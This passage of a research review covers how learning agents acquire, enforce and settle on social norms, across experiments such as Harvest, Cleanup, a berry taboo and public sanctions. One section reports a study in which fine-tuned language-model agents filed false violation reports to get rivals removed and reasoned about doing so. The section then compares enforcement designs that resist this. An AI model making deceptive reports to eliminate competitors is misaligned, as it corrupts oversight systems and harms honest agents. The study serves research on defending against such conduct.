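### Why Harvest went wrong

In Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards did far worse than selfishness, although it had kept the orchard alive in 2018. Its average was −1,935, with a 95% margin of ±4,576. Seven runs near zero and one near −15,500 would give almost exactly these figures. Each hit from the fining beam takes 51 off the total, so −15,500 means about 300 hits per episode. Probably most groups stopped harvesting and one fought constantly.

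The formula makes such fights easy to start. An agent that has just lost 50 to a fine is far behind all its co-players. In a group of seven, it then gains by fining any of them if α is above about 0.15. Fights can also happen without envy. Benevolent agents whose reward included estimates averaged −1,604 in Harvest, again with a margin that suggests one disastrous run.

The two studies differ in many ways:

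| | Hughes and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Agents | 5 | 7 |
| View | 15 × 15 squares | Whole map |
| Others' smoothed rewards as an input | Yes | No |
| Weights | α = 5, β = 0.05 | Chosen on three seeds |

The missing information about co-players' rewards may matter most. Without that information, an envious agent has to work out from the image who is ahead. In the Harvest game of Mohamed and colleagues, all co-players appear in the same colour, and the agents in the main experiments had no memory, so they could hardly tell whom to fine. Such an agent receives large penalties that it can neither predict nor reduce by aiming its fines well. Nobody has tested this explanation.

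The choice of weights is another possible cause. With weights near zero, the agents would have behaved like selfish ones and earned about 211, so either the search didn't include such weights or the three trial seeds gave misleading results. Training was also much shorter, at 5 million steps, while the 2018 agents took about 160 million to reach a score of around 250 in Cleanup, according to Yang and colleagues.

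The studies may also have counted failures differently. Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer agent collecting apples makes the results look too good. They wrote that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. This rule would also exclude groups that stopped harvesting. Mohamed and colleagues kept all eight runs.

With estimated rewards, agents avoided the disaster in Harvest but didn't achieve fairness. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates had a weaker envy term. They collected slightly more than selfish agents, but the poorest still got almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues think the reward model was weakest in this game because it relied on image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, and because fines of 50 dominated what it learned. In a control where agents ignored one another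 and only rescaled their own rewards, the poorest agent got 31, more than with any of the social preferences.

### Larger groups and other settings

The number of agents changed the results considerably. In Cleanup, inequity-averse groups with true rewards collected 820 apples with three agents, 964 with five and 345 with seven. With estimates and the forecast, the totals were 664, 1,353 and 1,006. In Harvest with nine agents, nearly every social preference led to large losses. The totals for inequity aversion were −12,818 with true rewards and −5,735 with estimates.

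Mohamed and colleagues suggest that in a larger group an inequity-averse agent has more co-players to fall behind, and that true rewards exaggerate each gap. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the inequity-aversion formula, which divides by the number of co-players. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimated rewards, which were nearly identical to the true ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98 in Cleanup.

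In Cleanup with seven agents, those with estimates but no forecast collected 1,069 apples, slightly more than those with the forecast, which also complicates the case for the forecast. The search chose a guilt weight of 0.1 for agents with estimates and 0.03 for agents with true rewards, which is a simpler explanation for why the agents with estimates did better. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the best settings found for each method, so the methods differ in more than the source of the rewards.

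Other social preferences are also sensitive to their settings. Xiang and colleagues found that mixed groups with social value orientations did best with a mean target of 75° in Cleanup but 15° in Harvest, so a value tuned for one game may not suit another.

### Seeing only part of the map

When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the 15 × 15 squares around it, inequity-averse agents that used the forecast and estimates of one another's rewards did much worse in Cleanup. Those without memory collected no apples, and those with memory collected about 400. The estimates were as accurate as before, so the forecast was the likely cause. Removing it raised the harvest of the agents without memory to 111 apples. With true rewards, inequity-averse agents collected 573 apples without the forecast and none with it.

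This probably happens because the critic has to estimate the value of another agent's position from a small window, which may show a part of the map it has rarely seen from that position. Its errors then create false gaps between agents, and a guilty agent gives up apples to close them. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update kept their harvest of about 1,280, perhaps because a bad estimate used this way only makes learning noisier and doesn't create a penalty to avoid.

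Even in this experiment, each agent received its co-players' views during training, including those of agents far outside its own window. This is a modest assumption when everyone sees the whole map, because an agent could work out what the others see. When views are limited, it requires access to the other agents' cameras, which rival manufacturers have little more reason to share than rewards. After training, each agent needs only its own view, so the method is most realistic where agents train together and then separate. No experiment has yet shown that it works when an agent must learn about its co-players only from what it sees itself.

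### When others value different things

An agent can use a model of its own reward to estimate another agent's reward correctly only if the same events are worth the same to both. This condition did not hold in the Cleanup experiment in which apples were worth double to two of the five agents. Agents that estimated others' rewards valued everyone's apples at their own rate, so they were in effect comparing how many apples each agent ate. The effect is similar to that of the normalisation used by Demir and colleagues, because an agent no longer looks better off just because its apples are worth more to it.

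The poorest inequity-averse agent earned 224 when agents estimated one another's rewards and 117 when they saw the true rewards. But agents that saw the true rewards didn't adjust their shares to the different values either, so the experiment can't show whether misjudging others does harm. A harder case would be a co-player that values something the agent has never been rewarded for, such as a clean river for its own sake, because the agent's model would assign it no value.

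An agent that can't see a co-player's rewards would have to infer them from the co-player's choices, but different motives can lead to the same choice. For example, an agent that cleans a river may value clean water or may care about the agents that eat the apples. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that even an observer that knows how altruistic each agent is can't fully determine the agents' rewards from their behaviour in a single group, and has to watch them in several.

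## How agents learn to enforce and obey a given rule

A rule against a particular act avoids some of this difficulty, because agents can enforce it by watching what others do, without working out anyone's rewards or motives. But punishing a free rider takes time, lowers the punisher's reward and may provoke retaliation, while the whole group benefits if the free rider reforms. Each member would therefore rather leave the punishing to others. In this second-order free-rider problem, an agent can contribute its full share to a public good and still free-ride on other agents' punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, since someone must then punish those who fail to do that, and so on.

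Envious agents lose reward when others have more than they do, so they fine others to narrow that gap, even without a separate reward for fining. Agents without this envy need another incentive to fine.

### People who pay to punish

People often punish free riders at their own expense. Sigmund (2007) describes an experiment in which Fehr and Gächter had groups play six rounds of a public goods game without fines and then six with them. Contributions fell in the first half and climbed quickly to almost 100% in the second. They climbed even when the experimenters formed new groups between rounds and players knew they would never meet the same person twice, which meant that only strangers would benefit if a punished free rider began to cooperate.

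Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, and the results were much less encouraging. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the project paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens. After seeing the contributions, players could take 3 tokens from another player for each token they spent. If one player spends 5 tokens to fine a free rider 15, and the free rider goes from contributing nothing to contributing all 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 more tokens, but the punisher's net gain is only 3 because of the 5 spent on the fine.

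In some cities, players punished those who matched or exceeded their own contributions as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing such contributors antisocial punishment, and it was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. Without fines, average contributions ranged from 25% to 58% of the tokens across cities. With fines, they ranged from 29% to 90% and were lowest where antisocial punishment was most common. In those cities, fining low contributors also did little to make them give more.

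Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment, because players who were punished more in one round did more of it in the next. They couldn't see who had fined them, but they had most reason to suspect high contributors. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Most earlier studies of punishment had used participants from places where antisocial punishment was rare.

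Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group poorer. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) tested 7,100 people in 360 versions of a public goods game, varying 14 features such as its length and whether players could communicate. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

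### A taboo on poisonous berries

Learning agents start with fewer skills than people do, and at first they can't recognise a violation or hit a moving target with a beam. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents acquire these skills when the rule is fixed in advance.

In each episode, eight agents from a population of twelve spend 1,000 steps looking for berries of 24 colours. One colour is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and cuts the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so working out which one caused the loss is a hard credit assignment problem. The poisonous berry differs from the others only in colour, and nobody can see that an agent is poisoned.

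A taboo gives agents an earlier signal. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it marked with a different colour, but it can't see its own mark. Every agent has a punishing beam and is rewarded for hitting another agent only if that agent is marked. A hit also removes the mark.

| Event | Points for the agent | Points for its target |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – |
| Eats a berry once poisoned | +1 | – |
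| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

An agent that punishes a marked agent still loses 20 points, but it also receives the 35 points that the target loses. The group therefore loses 20 points in total from a justified hit, compared with 55 from an unjustified one. The target loses the value of almost nine healthy berries. The punisher's net gain of 15 points is worth less than four berries, so chasing a marked agent is worthwhile only if it takes less time than finding four berries.

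Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no taboo, one in which the poisonous berry was taboo, and one in which a harmless berry was taboo as well. They call the extra taboo a "silly rule".

Agents never learned to avoid the poison unless their group had a taboo, in which case the time they spent poisoned fell quickly. After the early stages of training, groups with a taboo also earned more reward than groups without a rule, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

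The agents learned the necessary skills in a fixed order. First they stopped hitting unmarked agents, which had only ever lost them points. Then they became better at hitting marked ones, and the number of these hits rose sharply. Finally, they ate fewer forbidden berries, which left fewer marked agents to hit. This step came last because an agent can't learn to obey a taboo from punishment until its neighbours have learned to punish reliably.

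### Why a pointless rule helped

In the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one. This happened even though the harmless taboo makes agents lose points for eating good food, and every hit takes another 20 points from the group. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The fourth and fifth remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

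The proposed explanation is that enforcement is a general skill, while obedience has to be learned rule by rule. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate. A second taboo produces more marked agents early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes faster and more certain, which makes it easier for agents to learn what they are being punished for. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

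To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers switched learning off and put each one in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Agents from groups with the pointless rule were quicker to hit the marked agent and more reluctant to eat poisonous berries.

The evidence that practice causes the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the improvement itself. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance. (The 2021 manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, has the same payoffs but reports this correlation as −0.5.) Populations with both rules all punished a lot, so they varied less, which makes a correlation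 harder to detect. A better test would give agents extra practice at punishing without adding a second rule.

The advantage in earnings was also temporary. The manuscript suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless rule may eventually have offset the benefit, or that agents avoided poison clumsily, for example by moving more slowly.

Köster and colleagues offer their result as a partial explanation for the many human rules about dress, gestures and food that have no obvious use. They add that even if pointless rules benefit a group, this doesn't show that the rules arose for that reason. Other possible explanations are that such rules are easy ways to signal group membership, or that people pass them on along with useful customs because they can't tell which is which. For example, many cultures soak maize in an alkaline solution, often without knowing why this prevents long-term harm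 to health.

The experimenters chose which berries were taboo, programmed the marks and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment does not show agents inventing a norm. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a public official declared which acts were unlawful but ordinary citizens enforced the law and could take an outlaw's property. The 35-point reward for punishing removed the second-order free-rider problem, since an agent that left others to punish a marked neighbour missed out on points. There was also no first-order dilemma, because berries were so plentiful that one agent's eating did not reduce another's harvest, and the useful rule protected agents from their own mistakes.

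### What happens when punishing costs more than it earns

Dasgupta and Musolesi varied the bonus that agents received for punishing defectors in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five agents played in pairs, in episodes of ten rounds, and could punish after each round. Punishing lowered the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target had defected, the punisher also received a bonus of either 7 or 12, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2.

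When punishers lost 3, no population learned to punish, and none learned to cooperate. When punishers gained 2, every population converged on cooperation.

Some of the populations failed even though they had another possible incentive to punish. Each agent had a public reputation, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Agents could choose partners by reputation, and popular agents played more games, which in principle could have made up for the reward lost by punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to solve the second-order problem for learning agents.

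That may be too strong. Agents chose partners only at the start of an episode, so any benefit from a better reputation came well after the punishment that earned it. The network that decided whether to punish also had no information about reputations. And punishers gave up an unusually large amount relative to what their targets lost. Even with the smaller payment, they gave up as much as the target lost, compared with only a third as much in the game of Herrmann and colleagues.

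Dasgupta and Musolesi compared populations in which only the defector's partner could punish (direct punishment) with populations in which only an uninvolved agent could (third-party punishment). With the larger payment, third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but direct punishment left the population with more total reward.

For about the first 140 episodes, direct punishers often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation, and defection stayed common until about episode 350. The many defectors gave them plenty of opportunities to learn when punishment was worthwhile, and in the end they almost never punished a cooperator. Third-party punishers got their populations to cooperate much sooner but never fully stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that they saw too few defectors to learn the difference. If so, they had too little of the kind of practice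 that agents in the berry experiment got from the pointless rule.

### Fines that follow a formula

Paying punishers requires someone to decide which punishments deserve payment. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, dropped the payment and gave agents a built-in procedure for punishing. Agent i treats each co-player j as follows:

1. It learns what counts as defection. A network predicts, from what i sees and what the other agents do, which action by j would reduce i's own reward the most. It gives every available action a probability, and any action with a probability above average counts as a defection.
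2. It sets the size of the fine. The action with the highest probability gets a weight w of 1, and other defections get proportionally less.
3. It decides whether to fine at all. The chance of a fine is 1 minus the share of past periods in which j's defections were frequent and earlier fines had failed to reduce them.

A fine of weight w costs the punisher wc and the target wδ, where c and δ are constants that the researchers choose for each game. Each agent then learns from the reward

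rᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ c − Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δ,

where the first sum covers the fines it imposes and the second the fines it receives.

Suppose j has five possible actions, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two are above the average of 0.2, so they count as defections, with weights of 1 and 0.6. If fines have failed in three of ten past periods, i fines each defection with a probability of 0.7.

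Tang and colleagues work out when this should produce cooperation in a simple public goods game. Five agents can each contribute 1 unit, and the game triples the total and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and so loses 0.4. An agent that keeps its unit is fined δ by each of the four others, so contributing is better when 4δ is above 0.4, which means δ is above 0.1. Punishing also reduces the punisher's own reward. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully at every size of this reduction tested once δ reached 0.3. At 0.2, they did so only when the reduction was small.

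The researchers also tested the method in four games on a grid, including Coins and a version of the berry game in which a few agents can eat forbidden berries that permanently reduce the value of everyone else's. These are the rewards of the whole group, before fines:

| Game | Full method | Untrained defection network | Fines for every defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
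| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Berries | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Recognising defection was evidently essential, while adjusting the chance of a fine made almost no difference. The adjustment helps mainly against opponents that never change, because it stops the agent from wasting reward on fining them. It also creates a weakness, since an opponent that ignores fines for long enough will receive fewer fines.

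Most of the rival methods also let agents punish, but the agents generally failed to learn to do so usefully. One method gave agents an extra reward for punishing in line with the group's consensus. In Coins, both agents trained with it punished everything and never learned to collect coins, so rewarding punishment can also distract agents from the task.

In Tang and colleagues' method, the formula imposes the fines and the learned policy never decides whether to punish, so an agent can't free-ride by refusing to punish. The method's success therefore does not show that agents can learn to punish without being rewarded for it. If designers could opt out, each would do better to leave the procedure out of their own agent and let the others bear the burden of punishing.

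Defection is also defined only by harm to the punisher, so in a competition for apples it could include careful harvesting by a neighbour. The formula measures each action against the worst one available, so the worst action gets a full fine even when it does hardly any harm. The four games avoid most of these problems because the harmful action in each is easy to identify.

### Language models that report one another

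Language models can read a rule, so they don't have to discover it through punishment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, told groups of them the norms and let them report violations in three settings. In the first, agents write social media posts to promote products and compete for simulated users' votes. In the second, chatbots compete to give the answer users prefer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, where overfishing can destroy the stock. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. An agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

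Half of the agents in each group were "bad". Some had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others were told to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or explicit orders to misuse the reports.

At first, any report led to immediate removal. The bad agents broke more norms than the good ones and filed false reports against competitors. Those with the extra training did this in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate rivals. Good agents disappeared from these two settings nearly as fast as bad ones. This resembles antisocial punishment among people, but the motive looks more like competition than revenge.

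In the fishing setting, the specially trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since an agent that reports overfishing protects its own future catch. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because removing a careful fisher would also leave more fish for everyone else.

The researchers then compared this naive system with four others:

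- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report, and the system removes the target only if the model confirms a violation.
- **Backfire:** the system also removes anyone whose report fails the check.
- **Reputation:** reports from unreliable agents count for less. An agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), and the system checks a target only when the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3.
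- **Escalating reputation:** each rejected report does more damage than the one before. The f in the formula becomes k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k is a penalty factor.

Under the ordinary formula, an agent with ten confirmed and five rejected reports has a reputation of 12/18, the same as a newcomer's, so it can keep mixing true reports with false ones. Escalation with k = 3 lowers its reputation to 12/58, or about 0.21.

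Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how well it removed violators while sparing agents that followed the norms. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns below show results for the specially trained bad agents, and the last shows the worst result across all three settings and four kinds of bad agent.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
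|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No system was best in every case. Backfire did very well against agents explicitly told to file false reports, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot setting, because their false reports quickly got them removed. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, which makes it the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

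Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a clever adversary might attack the model that checks the reports. The scores also measure only removal, so they don't show whether the threat of a report made any agent follow the norms more closely. The experiment was a weak test of agents' willingness to enforce the norms, since they gave up almost nothing by reporting accurately. Even so, in early trials of the chatbot setting, good agents often failed to report obvious violations, and the researchers had to add a reminder to consider reporting.

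## How a group settles on a rule of its own

In the enforcement experiments described so far, the designers supplied either the rule or a formula for recognising violations. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues instead gave their agents a motive to punish whatever the rest of the group punishes, and let the group settle on what to punish.

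### Sanctions that everyone can see

The agents keep their rewards and policies private, but they share a record of punishments. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is within range of its punishing beam. Firing the beam counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. At each step, every agent receives a list of all the opportunities from the previous step, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.

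Vinitsky and colleagues compare this list to gossip, or to a database that cars from rival companies could all read and write. Public sanctions are easier to arrange than the shared reward information that most inequity-averse agents need, since any driver can honk at another. Agents must still share some information, because the list includes what each potential punisher could see. Counting inaction as approval is also crude, since an agent may not punish because it is busy eating.

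### Learning what the group punishes

Each agent trains its own classifier, a network separate from its policy. The classifier takes the image c that a potential punisher saw and outputs Ψ(c), an estimate of the probability that a member of the group would punish in that situation. Let z be 1 if the punisher fired and 0 if it did not. Over M opportunities, training minimises the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))],

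which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the punishments that happened and a low one to those that did not.

The agent then receives an added reward that depends on its own classifier. The agent gains α if it fires when Ψ is at least 0.5, loses β if it fires when Ψ is below 0.5, and gets no added reward if it doesn't fire. Here α and β are unrelated to envy and guilt. In one game α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, and in the other they were 1 and 2.

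Training repeats the following loop:

1. The agents play, sometimes fire at one another, and all receive the list of sanctions.
2. Each agent updates its classifier on the list.
3. Each agent updates its policy with A3C, to increase its reward from the game plus the added reward. The policy also receives the classifier's verdict as an input.
4. The new policies punish somewhat different behaviour, which changes the next list.

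Agents rarely punish, so a classifier could achieve a low loss by predicting that nobody ever does. To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues average the loss separately over punishments and non-punishments and give the two averages equal weight. An ideal classifier therefore puts Ψ above 0.5 for anything the group punishes more often than average, even if the group seldom punishes it.

Suppose grey and red agents are equally common, and early in training the group happens to fire at grey agents on 3% of opportunities and at red ones on 1%. An ideal classifier would output about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red. Firing at a grey agent now brings a reward of α and firing at a red one a penalty of β, so a small chance difference grows into a strong tendency to fire at grey agents. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

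### Two games with several solutions

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 patches of red, green and blue berries, and any agent can replant a patch in another colour. The chance that a berry grows on a patch is proportional to the number of patches of the same colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

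At the published growth rates, an even mix produces about 120 berries every 1,000 steps. The table shows what the group would earn in that time if agents ate every berry as it grew and each half of the group ate the same number.

| Field | Berries | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 120 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| All blue | 360 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
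| All red | 360 | 360 | 180 | 540 |
| All green | 360 | 180 | 360 | 540 |

The group therefore has to agree on a colour, and some agents have to spend time planting when they could be eating. Vinitsky and colleagues call these the start-up problem and the free-rider problem.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. The researchers made agents less likely to turn grey as one colour takes over the field, because there is less left to plant. They added this rule after they saw agents rapidly recolouring berries to avoid looking like free riders.

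The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the group cleans one kind much more than the other, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. (The growth formula in the appendix gives almost the same rate at every ratio, so it is presumably a misprint.) An agent's colour again shows which kind it last cleaned, and it turns grey after eating more than 20 apples without cleaning.

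In both games, a hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. Agents can also use the beam just to get rivals away from food, as in the harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues.

### As many punishments, but different targets

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times, and compared the results with those of ordinary A3C agents. With the classifier and the added reward, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half the field on average. In the pollution game, groups concentrated on one kind of pollution. Returns rose in both games, even though they include the losses from punishment and leave out the added reward.

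The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so a drop in firing cannot explain why the group earned more. The improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents hit.

The likelihood of being hit while a given colour is more direct evidence. Compared with ordinary agents in the berry game, the new agents punished grey agents and agents of the second most common colour more heavily relative to agents of the dominant colour. An agent could therefore lower its risk of being hit by planting, and by planting what most others planted. This is much better evidence of a norm than the constant tagging in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, because here many agents punished the same behaviour.

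The designers rewarded each agent for punishing in line with the group, which removes much of the second-order free-rider problem. They also coloured the agents by their recent work, which made some norms far easier to learn than others. But the group itself settled on which colour to plant and which agents to punish for not planting it.

### Why some groups planted blue

The bandwagon effect does not favour the better rule. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group can end up with a blue field. As the table shows, half the agents would earn more in an all-red field and the other half would earn the same. A blue field is still better than no agreement, since it produces more than twice the reward of an even mix.

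A group that has settled on blue can't easily change colour, because its agents would have to switch together. Others are likely to punish an agent that plants red, and a single red patch among 383 blue ones grows berries 383 times more slowly than its neighbours. Most runs changed little later in training, though some mostly blue fields drifted slightly and one run fell back into free riding.

Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their method might lead only to harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many bad norms, but it is a disadvantage for using the method in self-driving cars.

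A group could avoid bad norms if some process selected among them. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, by Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023), a norm is a table that fixes how much an agent in one job must pay or fine an agent in another. An algorithm repeatedly changes the table at random and keeps each change that raises the group's score, which is its average payoff minus a small penalty for each rule. Groups arrived at norms under which members periodically pay others to do useful jobs that would otherwise earn little.

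This kind of selection would reject an all-blue field, because red and green give a higher average. But Yaman and colleagues' agents must apply the table, and the algorithm can test each norm over a lifetime of learning. Yaman and colleagues interpret this as competition between groups with different norms, although they simulate only one group at a time. A single group of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents has no such process.

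Designers could also correct bad norms from outside the group. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, tested a monitoring system that detects violations of norms the designers declared and then adjusts the agents' rewards or policies. The system usually reduced violations, but its effect on inequality was mixed.

### What the method depends on

To find out which parts mattered, Vinitsky and colleagues varied the method in the pollution game, with ten runs for each variation.

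The timing of the classifiers' training mattered most. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training them after 50 or 100 million steps, while the policies continued to learn. (The main text and the appendix give different figures for the berry game.) When the researchers kept training the classifiers, returns rose sharply and then quickly fell. They suggest two possible reasons, neither of which has been tested. Agents may keep firing at cooperators by accident after free riding has become rare, which trains the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. Or the classifiers may lose the ability to classify free riding correctly once they stop receiving examples of it, and free riding then returns.

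Although the group settled on its own rule, the designers decided when that rule became fixed, based on when a classifier's accuracy passed 90% in a trial run. After that point an agent's behaviour can drift, but its learned model of what the group punishes can't change. This would be a serious limitation in a world where the best rule changes.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves still did better than ordinary agents. They did worse than agents with the full public list of sanctions, probably because they had far fewer examples. Setting both α and β to 0.9 reduced returns slightly. An apple is worth 1, so at these values an agent can profit from an unjustified hit if the hit wins it an apple.

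The classifier also takes only a single image as input, so it can learn only rules that agents can check from one image. For example, it can learn to disapprove of grey agents, but not of an agent that has skipped its turn, unless the game displays whose turn it is.

### Norms as signals

Game theory offers one explanation of why a group might keep a rule it reached by accident. Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, compares a norm to a choreographer who tells each player what to do based on some signal. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the instruction while the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the standard example. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, players choose independently.

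Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, works through this example, building on Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*. A norm here combines an instruction for the player with an expectation about what the other player will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers meet at a crossing. Suppose each gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is for each to stop at random half the time. They then average 2 points each and crash in a quarter of their meetings.

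With lights added, both drivers see stop 20% of the time. The rest of the time, one sees go and the other sees stop, with each driver equally likely to get the go signal. If both obey, they average 2.6 each and never crash. A driver who sees stop knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other sees go, so stopping is worth 1.67 on average and going is worth 1.33. A driver who sees go knows that the other will stop, so going is worth 4 and stopping is worth 3. Each driver therefore does better by obeying if the other obeys, even without a threat of punishment.

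But drivers could also do the opposite of what the lights show. They would then crash in the 20% of meetings where both see stop, and their average payoff would be 2.0, no better than without lights. By the same kind of calculation, a driver who expects others to follow this backward norm still does best to follow it. Puelma Touzel simulated populations in which drivers copy norms that earn higher payoffs. When the lights often showed stop to both drivers, populations settled on obeying them from almost any starting point. When this happened less often, a substantial share of starting points led to the backward norm instead.

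The choice of berry colour has much the same structure, since the best colour for an agent to plant depends on what the others plant. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so no signal makes it worthwhile on its own, and the group also needs sanctions. Gintis argues that when the signal is based on incomplete information, a norm works only if people are disposed to follow it even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. The added reward gives Vinitsky and colleagues' agents a similar disposition to punish.

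### Reputation without a scoring rule

Groups can also keep order by remembering who behaved well. In their experiments, Dasgupta and Musolesi set how much each act raised or lowered an agent's reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn this for themselves in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Ten agents meet in random pairs, and each keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. The scores have no fixed meaning. One network combines an agent's scores with those of its neighbours, as a form of gossip. A second adjusts a partner's score after each meeting, using their last two meetings. The third, the policy, uses the scores to decide how to act. All three networks learn together from the rewards of the game.

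In the main game, an agent can give up some of its own reward to give its partner 0.5. When giving meant losing 0.1, agents with learned reputations cooperated more than agents with an earlier reputation method and more than selfish PPO agents, which ended up defecting. When it meant losing 0.3, agents with learned reputations cooperated most in networks where a few agents had many connections. The benefit was smaller in Coins. Cooperation fell substantially without the gossip network and did not develop at all without the network that learns from meetings.

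When all ten agents were connected, they tended to refuse partners with whom they had just cooperated and to help those with whom they had just defected. Two agents that did this strictly would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This pattern is closer to the reverse of the eight simple rules that theoretical work on reputation has found to sustain cooperation, under which an agent generally helps a partner who cooperated last time.

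Song and colleagues count a norm as having emerged when agents come to judge one another consistently, as these agents did. A norm under which agents approve some behaviour and sanction other behaviour is harder to find here, since an agent that helps may be refused next time. The agreement was also partly built in, because the training loss includes a term that pulls each agent's scores towards its neighbours' average.

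### What would make such a norm fair

A norm can be stable, meaning that nobody gains by breaking it alone, and still divide its benefits unfairly. Gintis gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Each gets 2 points for their own favourite, 1 for the other's and nothing if they go separately. A norm that the man always decides is stable, but gives him 2 and her 1. She still does better than with no norm, since independent random choices would give each of them only two thirds of a point on average. Tossing a coin that both can see would be just as stable and give each 1.5 on average.

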